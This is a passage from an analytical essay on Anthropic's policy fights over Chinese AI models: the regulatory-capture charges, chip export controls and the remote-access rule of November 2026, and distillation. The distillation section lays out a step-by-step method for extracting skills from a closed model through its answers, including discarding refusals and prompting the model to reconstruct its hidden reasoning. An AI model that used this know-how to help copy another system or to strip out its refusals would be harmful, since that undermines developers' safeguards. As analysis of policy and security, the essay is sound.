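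Lobbying totals don't give much evidence of whether Anthropic wanted a ban, either. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). But it was also fighting the Pentagon that winter over military use of its models, which probably explains some of the increase. Meta and Google, which later signed the letter for open weights, together spent $10 million on all their interests in Washington, more than six times as much as Anthropic.

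The officials who took the meetings could settle the matter. A named official's account of a specific request, or a memo released under the Freedom of Information Act, would be much stronger evidence than anonymous summaries. Amodei could also help by publishing what Anthropic sent to the Commerce Department and the White House about Chinese models. Until such evidence appears, his denial that Anthropic advocated a ban on Chinese models rests largely on his word, though his public record since 2023 is consistent with it.

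### The charge of regulatory capture

A company can seek to profit from a rule without wanting a ban, so the charge of regulatory capture could be right even if Amodei's denial is true and he sincerely believes in the rules. The economist Bruce Yandle made this point with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly benefited because legal sellers had to close. Anthropic might both believe in the rules and profit from them, so judging Amodei's sincerity won't show how his proposals would affect competitors.

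The argument resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker said on the All-In podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker took this as evidence that Anthropic wanted to decide, together with the government, who could use powerful AI. Sacks called the remark hubristic and repeated the charge of capture. Kahn reports that Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called it "complete and utter nonsense", and that Sacks then pointed out that Amodei himself hadn't directly addressed it.

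Baker's story deserves very little weight. It is hearsay from people he didn't name, and the company flatly denied it. Even if Amodei said it, boasting about how large Anthropic might become is not the same as asking the government to remove its competitors.

Amodei's reply, a long post on X on 15 August, was about regulation in general. Fortune (2026) describes him as rejecting a false choice between the view that regulation leads to capture and the view that spreading AI widely, including through open models, is the problem. He wrote that whether a rule entrenches big companies depends on what is in it. He said that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to the most advanced models.

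This is true of the rules he had in mind. SB 1047 had a $100 million training-cost threshold, SB 53 has a $500 million revenue threshold, and the July 2025 transparency proposal also had thresholds. A five-person start-up that fine-tunes an open model for dentists would have had no duties under any of them, so the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden small developers with paperwork is wrong.

But Sacks's complaint in July was about open-source competition, and the open models that compete with Claude come from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and perhaps in future from Nvidia or Meta, rather than from five-person start-ups. A rule limited to the frontier would apply to exactly these models once they got close enough to the frontier to matter commercially. Anthropic's newer proposal also depends on how capable a model is, so a small lab that trained an unusually strong model would lose the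 protection of a revenue threshold.

Amodei's exemptions also don't help start-ups that use other companies' models. More than 200 start-ups in the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House science adviser and the commerce secretary in July to oppose a ban on open-weight models, WIRED reported. If a testing rule kept the next Kimi model off American servers, these companies would have no obligations under it but would still pay more for AI, and some of that money would go to Anthropic.

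There is some direct evidence that Anthropic tried to burden competitors. According to The Information, Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied for government reviews to also cover lagging rivals such as Meta and SpaceXAI. Some of the rivals wanted the reviews to concentrate on Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models are the most capable. The lobbying looks like capture, though any company would ask for the same thing if the government proposed to inspect it and not its competitors. The companies discussed using an evaluation of dangerous capabilities to decide which models need a longer review, which is fairer than a list of names and would presumably let a weak model from Meta pass quickly.

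Several facts count against the idea that Anthropic is running a successful scheme. Revenue-based penalties would hit it harder than almost any other AI company. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that its sales were running at $65 billion a year in August, so a penalty of 1% of revenue would cost it about $650 million. Anthropic also has little influence over the people who would write the rules. The Pentagon blacklisted it in February, and according to Axios, the export controls that took Fable and Mythos offline in June came after Anthropic disputed how serious a security flaw was. A company that had captured its regulator would expect better treatment. Anthropic could still be trying to influence the rules and failing, or hoping for a friendlier administration.

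Kahn defends Amodei by comparing AI to restaurants. San Francisco has plenty of food safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants, he writes, so regulation needn't destroy competition. He admits that big chains find it easier to comply. But while any restaurant can keep its fridge cold, an open-weight developer may have no way to pass a strict safety test, however much it spends. If so, the rule would remove a whole type of product as well as the careless suppliers.

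That would benefit Anthropic commercially, and Amodei's reply about exemptions doesn't address it. But if a model could help a novice cause an epidemic, keeping its weights private would be sensible even though closed labs gained from it. The accusers have interests too, since many of them invest in companies that want cheap models. Sacks summed up the August argument by writing that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is too powerful to centralise. They would disagree about this even if Anthropic had no commercial interest in it.

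## Chip export controls as the answer to Chinese models

Amodei's main alternative to banning Chinese models is to stop selling China the chips that train them. He calls this the "most efficient and direct way" to keep an authoritarian state from building stronger models than the United States has. In its July post, Anthropic gives the reasoning in a single sentence, which breaks down as follows:

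1. A model's capability rises predictably with the compute used to train it.
2. Large amounts of compute need advanced chips.
3. China can make only a limited number of these itself.
4. So without American chips, China cannot build more powerful models than the United States.

"American chips" mostly means chips designed by Nvidia and made in Taiwan. The US government claims control over them anywhere in the world because they are made with American software and equipment.

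The argument also depends on a premise that Amodei leaves out, which is that Chinese labs don't use chips so efficiently that they can beat American labs with fewer of them.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict how well a model will turn out from its size and the amount of training data. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

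L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next). The loss can't fall below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

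Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so ten times the compute pays for about 3.16 times the parameters and 3.16 times the tokens:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 0.247 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.175 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.124 |

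Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the avoidable loss. That trend is reliable enough for companies to bet billions on, but the returns diminish. A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute will be behind, but not hopelessly, and it can catch up if it learns to use its compute ten times as efficiently.

The exact constants depend on the data and the model's design, and researchers at Epoch AI later got somewhat different ones from the same experiments. A bigger problem for Amodei is that the formula predicts loss, while he is worried about hacking, weapons and surveillance. Models generally get better at such things as the loss falls, so "predictably" is fair for the overall trend, but it is too strong for any particular danger because nobody has a formula for when a particular skill will appear. The formula also doesn't cover reinforcement learning after the main training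 run, which is the source of much of a modern model's ability.

### How much compute Kimi K3 took

The model card for Kimi K3 gives no figure for training compute, but the 6 × N × D rule gives a rough one, counting only the parameters active on each token:

6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

The 104 billion figure comes from Moonshot AI and is fairly solid, since anyone can check it against the released files. The 15.5 trillion is a guess based on the previous model's token count, given in the Kimi Team's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). A larger model that also handles images and video may well have had more, and 30 trillion tokens would nearly double the estimate. The factor of 6 (two operations per parameter to run the model forwards, four to work out the adjustments) leaves out some of the computation needed for long texts. A range of 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP seems reasonable for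 the main training run.

The formula leaves out the compute Moonshot used on experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI compared the accounts of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai with the models they had published, and found that final training runs took up less than half of each company's research compute. If Moonshot is similar, K3 took at least twice as much compute as the formula suggests.

This can be converted into chips and weeks using the 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips that Moonshot could use through Alibaba, according to The Next Web. An H100, the standard Hopper chip, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a large training run typically gets around 40% of that. But some Hopper chips are H20s, which Nvidia weakened to comply with earlier US limits. Moonshot had at least some H20s, since it mentions running tests on them in the notes to its benchmark results.

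| Chips | 15.5 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 20,000 H20s | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 20,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs (at 30% of peak speed) | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 760 H100s | 1 year | 2 years |

Moonshot may also have used better hardware. The US government says Moonshot bought systems with Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

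These numbers weaken Amodei's argument for export controls. A company with 20,000 good chips can do a K3-sized training run in about a month, so controls would have to be very tight to prevent another. On the lower estimate, K3 took about a quarter of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier, yet it is a far better model, so chips clearly aren't the only thing that matters.

They matter more for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving millions of users than for the final training run. They also matter for training larger models. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reports that Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips to train K4, which would be significantly larger than K3.

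### How many chips China can make

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. For comparison, Anthropic alone signed a deal in October 2025 for up to a million of Google's AI chips.

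These figures are old, and planned production may differ from actual output. They still support Amodei's third step, because one American company was arranging to get more chips than China's leading maker expected to produce in a year. But a tenth of Huawei's 2025 output could, in theory, have trained K3 in under two months, so the figures don't support the idea that China would be helpless without Nvidia. Huawei's software is less mature, though, and large training runs on its chips have been harder to keep going.

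The argument also has a gap when applied to the scenario Amodei fears, a secret model for the army and the security ministry. The Chinese government could take chips from several companies and use them all in a single training run, so the relevant number is China's total stock of chips, including those it has bought, smuggled and made since 2022. American labs would probably still have more chips, but the margin would be smaller than a comparison between Moonshot and Anthropic suggests.

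### What American companies may sell to China

The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the rules in January 2026. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips, and introduced case-by-case review. The change did not cover the more powerful Blackwell chips.

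The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a third-party laboratory to test every shipment, the buyer to screen remote users, and the applicant to list remote users in China and seven other places. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also reports a 25% tariff and a volume cap of 50% of American sales of the same chip.

Amodei opposes selling China any powerful chips, so for him this was a step backwards. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so a licensed shipment of 20,000 could train another model like K3 in a few weeks. Beijing's own controls on importing Nvidia chips have been a second obstacle to such sales, though Ferreira reports that Moonshot got round those too.

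Controls on chipmaking equipment act more slowly than controls on chips but may matter more, because they limit how many chips China can make for itself. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Netherlands has never let it ship one to China. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands also restrict some older types of equipment. Chinese factories can still make advanced chips with the equipment they have, but the process takes more steps and produces more defects. There are exceptions for foreign companies with plants in China. Introl reports that the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix, which used to have standing permission, now need annual licences for their tools.

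Chinese designers can also try to have chips made abroad. American rules presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip until the factory shows that it isn't. In November 2026 the Commerce Department narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

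Amodei complains of "rampant smuggling", and the available estimates suggest he's right, although they are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate of 140,000 would be seven times the number that Alibaba reportedly made available to Moonshot.

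A more recent case involves far fewer chips. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal for 32 servers with B300s, a Blackwell chip that the United States bans from China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips. Repeating K3's main training run on them would take well over a year, but they would be useful for experiments.

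Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them, and for a long time it was mostly legal. The export rules covered shipping chips to China, but they didn't stop a data centre in Malaysia from buying them lawfully and letting engineers in Beijing log in.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, this made it possible to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations outside China, and nobody knows how many were sent in the following year. The Commerce Department closed that route in May 2026 by issuing guidance that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they are. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the guidance let data centres keep using the chips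 they already had.

That still left data centres with non-Chinese owners. In early November, Hess (2026) wrote in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that Moonshot was looking for capacity from European neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia had started to limit such rentals itself. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, describes a requirement that non-Chinese customers make up 51% of its partners' business, and reports that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. Chips still get past the controls, but the black-market price shows that the controls also make them scarce.

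### The rule of 19 November 2026

The government closed most of the rental route two weeks later. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing limits through third countries. The bureau also says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export regulation.

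Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the faster B200s.

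K3's main run would take at least a year on 760 H100s, as the last row of the table above shows. The threshold is therefore about right for its purpose. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a model or try out ideas, but not enough in one place to train a frontier model in reasonable time. Splitting the job between sites doesn't avoid the threshold, because data centres that share work over a network count as one.

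Morrison Foerster describes other features that make the rule hard to avoid. The rule covers American chips even inside foreign-made servers, and it applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Exporters also now need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though companies with American headquarters are exempt.

Data centres that already had large Chinese customers got 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. (Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) wrongly says the whole rule takes effect after 90 days.) Data centres that keep renting to these customers without a licence "face future export restrictions". This wording reflects a legal weakness in the rule, because the government controls the chips but not their rental, and its main threat against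 someone who already owns chips is to refuse them more. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

Even so, the rule had an effect within days. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* cited two people who said Moonshot had given up a deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) put the price of renting a B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October. At that price, $150 million buys about 19 million hours, or some 2,200 chips running for a year. That is roughly six times the computing time of K3's main run on the lower estimate. Long contracts are usually cheaper, so the deal may have covered more hours than this. The hourly price later fell by 7%, to $7.19, and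 Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace the Chinese ones.

People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Suppose each new Moonshot model is three months behind the American frontier when it comes out. With releases every six months, Moonshot's best model is nine months behind just before its replacement arrives, and six behind on average. With yearly releases, those figures become 15 and nine. That would be a substantial delay, but the estimate comes from unnamed sources describing a worst case, and Moonshot might have reasons to exaggerate, such as getting more help from Beijing.

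The cause of Z.ai's delay is harder to identify because two restrictions tightened in the same few months. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source told The Business Times that the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already late, and the same source partly blamed American companies' better defences against distillation, the other way to get round a chip shortage. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) also presents distillation as a threat to the chip curbs.

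### The bills before Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22, Introl reports. It would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote use of controlled chips. The November rule already covers part of this, but a law would cover the rental itself, and a later administration couldn't drop it as easily as this one dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

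Another bill, the Chip Security Act, is meant to curb smuggling by requiring exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. This could reveal, for example, that a chip sold to Singapore had ended up in Shenzhen. Nvidia argues that building tracking or remote control into chips would make them less secure and less attractive to buyers.

On 3 December lawmakers were still considering whether to put stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill, and were waiting for President Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

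### How far behind Chinese models are

Amodei's fourth step is a prediction, and so far nothing has contradicted it. No Chinese lab has publicly taken the overall lead. The estimates of the gap vary with what people measure:

- In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores to put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.
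- Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives up to nine months as how far back Chinese models may drop under the new restrictions. That is a forecast.

The first two compare open-weight models with closed ones, but the best open-weight models are Chinese, so they roughly compare China with America. Three months is probably low, because Chinese models tend to do better on benchmarks than in everyday use, as Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, and American labs have stronger models that they haven't released. On the other hand, nobody can measure a secret Chinese model, the kind Amodei fears most.

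K3 alarmed people in July because it looked like a sudden leap. Mowshowitz points out that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's capabilities index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. K3 is therefore poor evidence that the controls had just stopped working.

It isn't good evidence that the controls were working either. After nearly four years of controls, Chinese labs were a few months behind. Without them, Chinese labs might have been level, or just as far behind, since following is easier than leading and American labs have more money. The November rule offers a better test. If Chinese models slip from three months behind to nine over the next year while American progress stays on trend, the likely cause will be the tighter restrictions on chips and distillation together.

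### Efficiency

A common reply to Amodei is that the chip shortage has made Chinese labs better. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." She said this forced the company to concentrate on research and efficiency. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* cites a similar comment from Dylan Patel, who founded the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, that K3's small and very talented team made up for a lot of its compute deficit.

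The gains are large if the companies' claims are accurate. Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold improvement for K3 over K2, which would be as good as having 2.5 times the chips. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model it released in November, match models three or four times its size.

But an efficiency gain lets a lab overtake its rivals only if they can't copy it. Moonshot and Z.ai publish their weights, which show much of the design, so an American lab can apply the same idea on a bigger cluster. American labs mostly keep their own discoveries secret, so they gain more from the exchange. Efficiency explains how Chinese labs stay close with fewer chips, but not how they would get ahead, unless they started keeping their best ideas secret or found something that works only for them.

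### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has the most to lose from chip controls, and its case against them is partly about money. In 2025 it took a $4.5 billion charge after Washington suddenly required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Lost sales also mean less money for research. This objection was weak in 2026, when American cloud companies were competing for almost every chip Nvidia could supply and could buy those that didn't go to China. Asian data-centre operators that had built for Chinese tenants have a stronger complaint.

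Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive (Inquisitr reports that he resigned in November 2026), called the controls a failure at a trade show in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95% to 50% while Chinese rivals grew. On this view, controls create a protected market for Huawei, whose chips and software improve because Chinese developers have to use them, and the United States eventually loses both the sales and the leverage.

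Some of that has happened. But China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before 2022, and it kept import controls in place when the US offered the H200 in January 2026. A government that turns away foreign chips to help its own chipmakers would probably have helped them without US export controls too. Chinese factories also lack equipment that can't be bought quickly. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip. If Amodei is right that the decisive years are close, whether China is short of chips now matters more than whether it is self-sufficient in the mid-2030s. Huang's argument gets stronger the longer powerful AI takes to arrive.

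One objection to export controls is that they leak, punishing honest sellers while smugglers and middlemen get rich. The history since 2022 partly supports this, because each rule has left a gap that Chinese companies have found. But that is at least as much an argument for better rules as for none. The scrapped Indonesian deal shows that a rule can change what a determined buyer does.

Anthropic has its own interests in the export controls. ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic is a strategic partner of Nvidia, so Amodei is arguing against a supplier's wishes, which takes some independence. But the controls also slow some of Anthropic's competitors and leave more chips for Anthropic, which needs enormous amounts of computing power, so Amodei gives up very little by supporting them.

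### Models that are already public

Chip controls can do almost nothing about Kimi K3, whose weights are already public. Running the model takes a tiny fraction of the hardware that training it took. Each copy runs on 64 accelerators, so a Chinese company could rent enough for about 11 copies in a foreign data centre without reaching the new threshold. The threshold doesn't apply to an attacker in a country that isn't under these controls.

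The United States briefly planned to control model weights themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule created a category for the weights of certain advanced models, but it excluded published weights and covered exports of American technology, which K3 is not. The Commerce Department formally abolished the category in November.

The controls can affect the next model and how widely its maker can serve it. Amodei claims only that they reduce misuse indirectly, by hampering the training of models that American law can't reach, which is plausible. He doesn't mention that they might also encourage open releases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing weights helps a company like Moonshot gain influence when it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. If he is right, a tighter chip shortage gives Chinese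 labs one more reason to release their models openly. There would be fewer of these models, and they would come later, but like K3, they would be impossible to withdraw.

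## Distillation and Anthropic's call for government action

Amodei's second measure is a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks lets Chinese labs partly evade the chip controls.

### How a lab distills a model it can only query

The makers of Claude and GPT don't sell their weights, so a lab that wants to copy a skill has to work from the text of the answers. It goes roughly like this:

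1. The lab picks a skill, such as fixing bugs in large programs, and writes thousands of tasks that need it. It can ask the stronger model, the teacher, to invent more.
2. It sends each task to the teacher several times and saves the answers.
3. It filters them. Code has to pass tests, and a maths answer has to match a known solution. The lab throws away refusals and muddled answers.
4. It fine-tunes its own model, the student, on what is left, so that the student becomes more likely to write the same answers.
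5. It gives the student new tasks and has the teacher grade the attempts. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the student to produce more answers like those that scored well.

The grading step is most useful for work that has no automatic test, such as a legal memo. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria.

The most valuable training text is the long reasoning that a modern model writes before it answers, which closed labs usually hide or summarise. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reconstruction may differ from the original reasoning, but a student model can still learn from it if the steps are sound.

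### What a student can learn from text alone

In step 4 the lab minimises the loss, as in ordinary training, but on text the teacher wrote. With enough samples, this moves the student's next-word probabilities towards the teacher's, even though the lab never sees the teacher's probabilities, but it is slow. If the teacher gives a word a probability of 8%, the lab needs about a hundred answers to the same prompt to estimate that figure to within about three percentage points, whereas it would need only one query if it could see the probabilities.

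The student model can learn whatever the teacher's answers show, such as how to break a problem into parts or when to run a test. The answers don't directly reveal the teacher's design or training methods, and the student learns nothing about subjects the lab didn't ask about. It also doesn't acquire Claude's classifiers, and a lab that filters out refusals removes the examples that would teach the student to refuse.

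Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had barely improved on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. They had mostly copied ChatGPT's style, and the researchers concluded that developers would gain more by starting from a better base model.

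Distillation works much better when the examples contain reasoning and the student model is already competent. For its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 answers prepared with R1, its own reasoning model, and trained another copy by reinforcement learning without a teacher. On a 2024 American school mathematics contest, the distilled copy scored 72.6%, the other copy 47.0%, and R1 79.8%.

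The student model stayed below its teacher, as expected from imitation. Reinforcement learning can improve it further wherever a program can check the answer, because the student is rewarded for solutions the teacher never wrote. A lab can also distill from several teachers. Amodei's claim that distillation cannot produce capabilities equal to America's is therefore fair as a general rule but too absolute for particular skills. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on several of Moonshot's benchmarks.

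### Why copying costs less than discovery

Suppose a lab wants a million correct solutions to hard programming tasks, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. The cost of one correct solution is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. At Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens, an attempt costs $0.50. The lab's own model might cost $3 per million tokens, or $0.03 per attempt, but it fails more often. The success rates below are invented to show the pattern.

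| Model making the attempts | Success rate | Cost per correct solution | Cost of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | $1 | $1 million |
| Student, skill almost absent | 0.1% | $30 | $30 million |
| Student, some skill | 3% | $1 | $1 million |
| Student, fairly good | 10% | $0.30 | $0.3 million |

Distillation takes one-thirtieth of the resources of training without it when the student model almost never succeeds at a task, but it saves nothing once the student succeeds 3% of the time. It therefore helps a lab most with skills its models lack, and helps less as the lab catches up. This fits Amodei's view that distillation can bring China close to the frontier but not past it.

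The table leaves out what may be the largest saving, which is that the copier skips much of the research behind the teacher model. The teacher's developer had to find out which tasks and training methods produce the skill, and it paid for the experiments that failed.

Training on the copied answers also takes little compute. A million solutions total 10 billion tokens, and training a model of K3's active size on them takes 6 × 104 billion × 10 billion, or about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is well under 0.1% of the estimate for K3's main run. Anthropic argued in February that extraction at scale needs advanced chips, so chip controls also limit distillation. The argument is weak for the first four steps, because the sampling runs on the American company's chips and the fine-tuning needs few. It is stronger for the fifth step, reinforcement learning, which uses much more compute.

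### Anthropic's accusations of February and June 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It added Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. According to a Reuters report on the letter, carried by AsiaOne as *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab, who allegedly used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

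| Company | Alleged exchanges | Tokens, at an assumed 3,000 each | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.45 billion | Reasoning, grading |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 10 billion | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 39 billion | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 86 billion | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

The skills in Alibaba's row come from The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. DeepSeek is the most famous of the four, but its alleged campaign made up only about 1% of the February total.

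Anthropic said in February that it had identified the labs by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and the details attached to each request, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

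Anthropic's account is detailed enough to take seriously. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but it published only a summary with one approximate example of a prompt. Outsiders can't check the attribution without the logs. Anthropic would find it hard to release them without exposing its detection methods, but a neutral auditor could examine them in private. The February post includes no response from the three labs, and Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters about the June letter.

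According to RANE (2026), Anthropic asked Congress to limit China's access to advanced computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that American labs could share what they know about distillation. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, adds that Anthropic suggested penalties and pointed out that Alibaba is listed on a New York stock exchange. Anthropic also called the campaign brazen because it came just weeks after the White House had promised to fight distillation. According to Anthropic's dates, the campaign began on 22 April, the day before that promise, though most of it took place after the promise.

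Others had complained about distillation before Anthropic did. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, reports that David Sacks, then in the White House, said in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI made a similar accusation to lawmakers in February 2026.

DeepSeek has partly answered OpenAI's charge. In material published with a *Nature* paper on R1 in September 2025, it said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible because the web contains a lot of such text. For the same reason, a model that sounds like ChatGPT, or even calls itself ChatGPT, wasn't necessarily trained on answers collected through fake accounts.

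### The government's accusations

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, signed a memorandum, NSTM-4, saying that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. He promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore" ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. He was less worried than Anthropic about the results. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he wrote that distilled models don't match the originals' full capabilities and argued that they may hold up poorly as detection improves.

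The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks. That is a different offence from distillation, in which distillers send questions to a service open to paying customers, though allegedly under false names.

China's embassy objected to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the claims groundless. The State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

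On 22 July, Moonshot was accused of distilling Fable to develop K3. Researchers quickly pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations instead (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told reporters it was too early to say whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's systems (Axios). China's Commerce Ministry also said there was no evidence, and argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for copying to explain them (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET).

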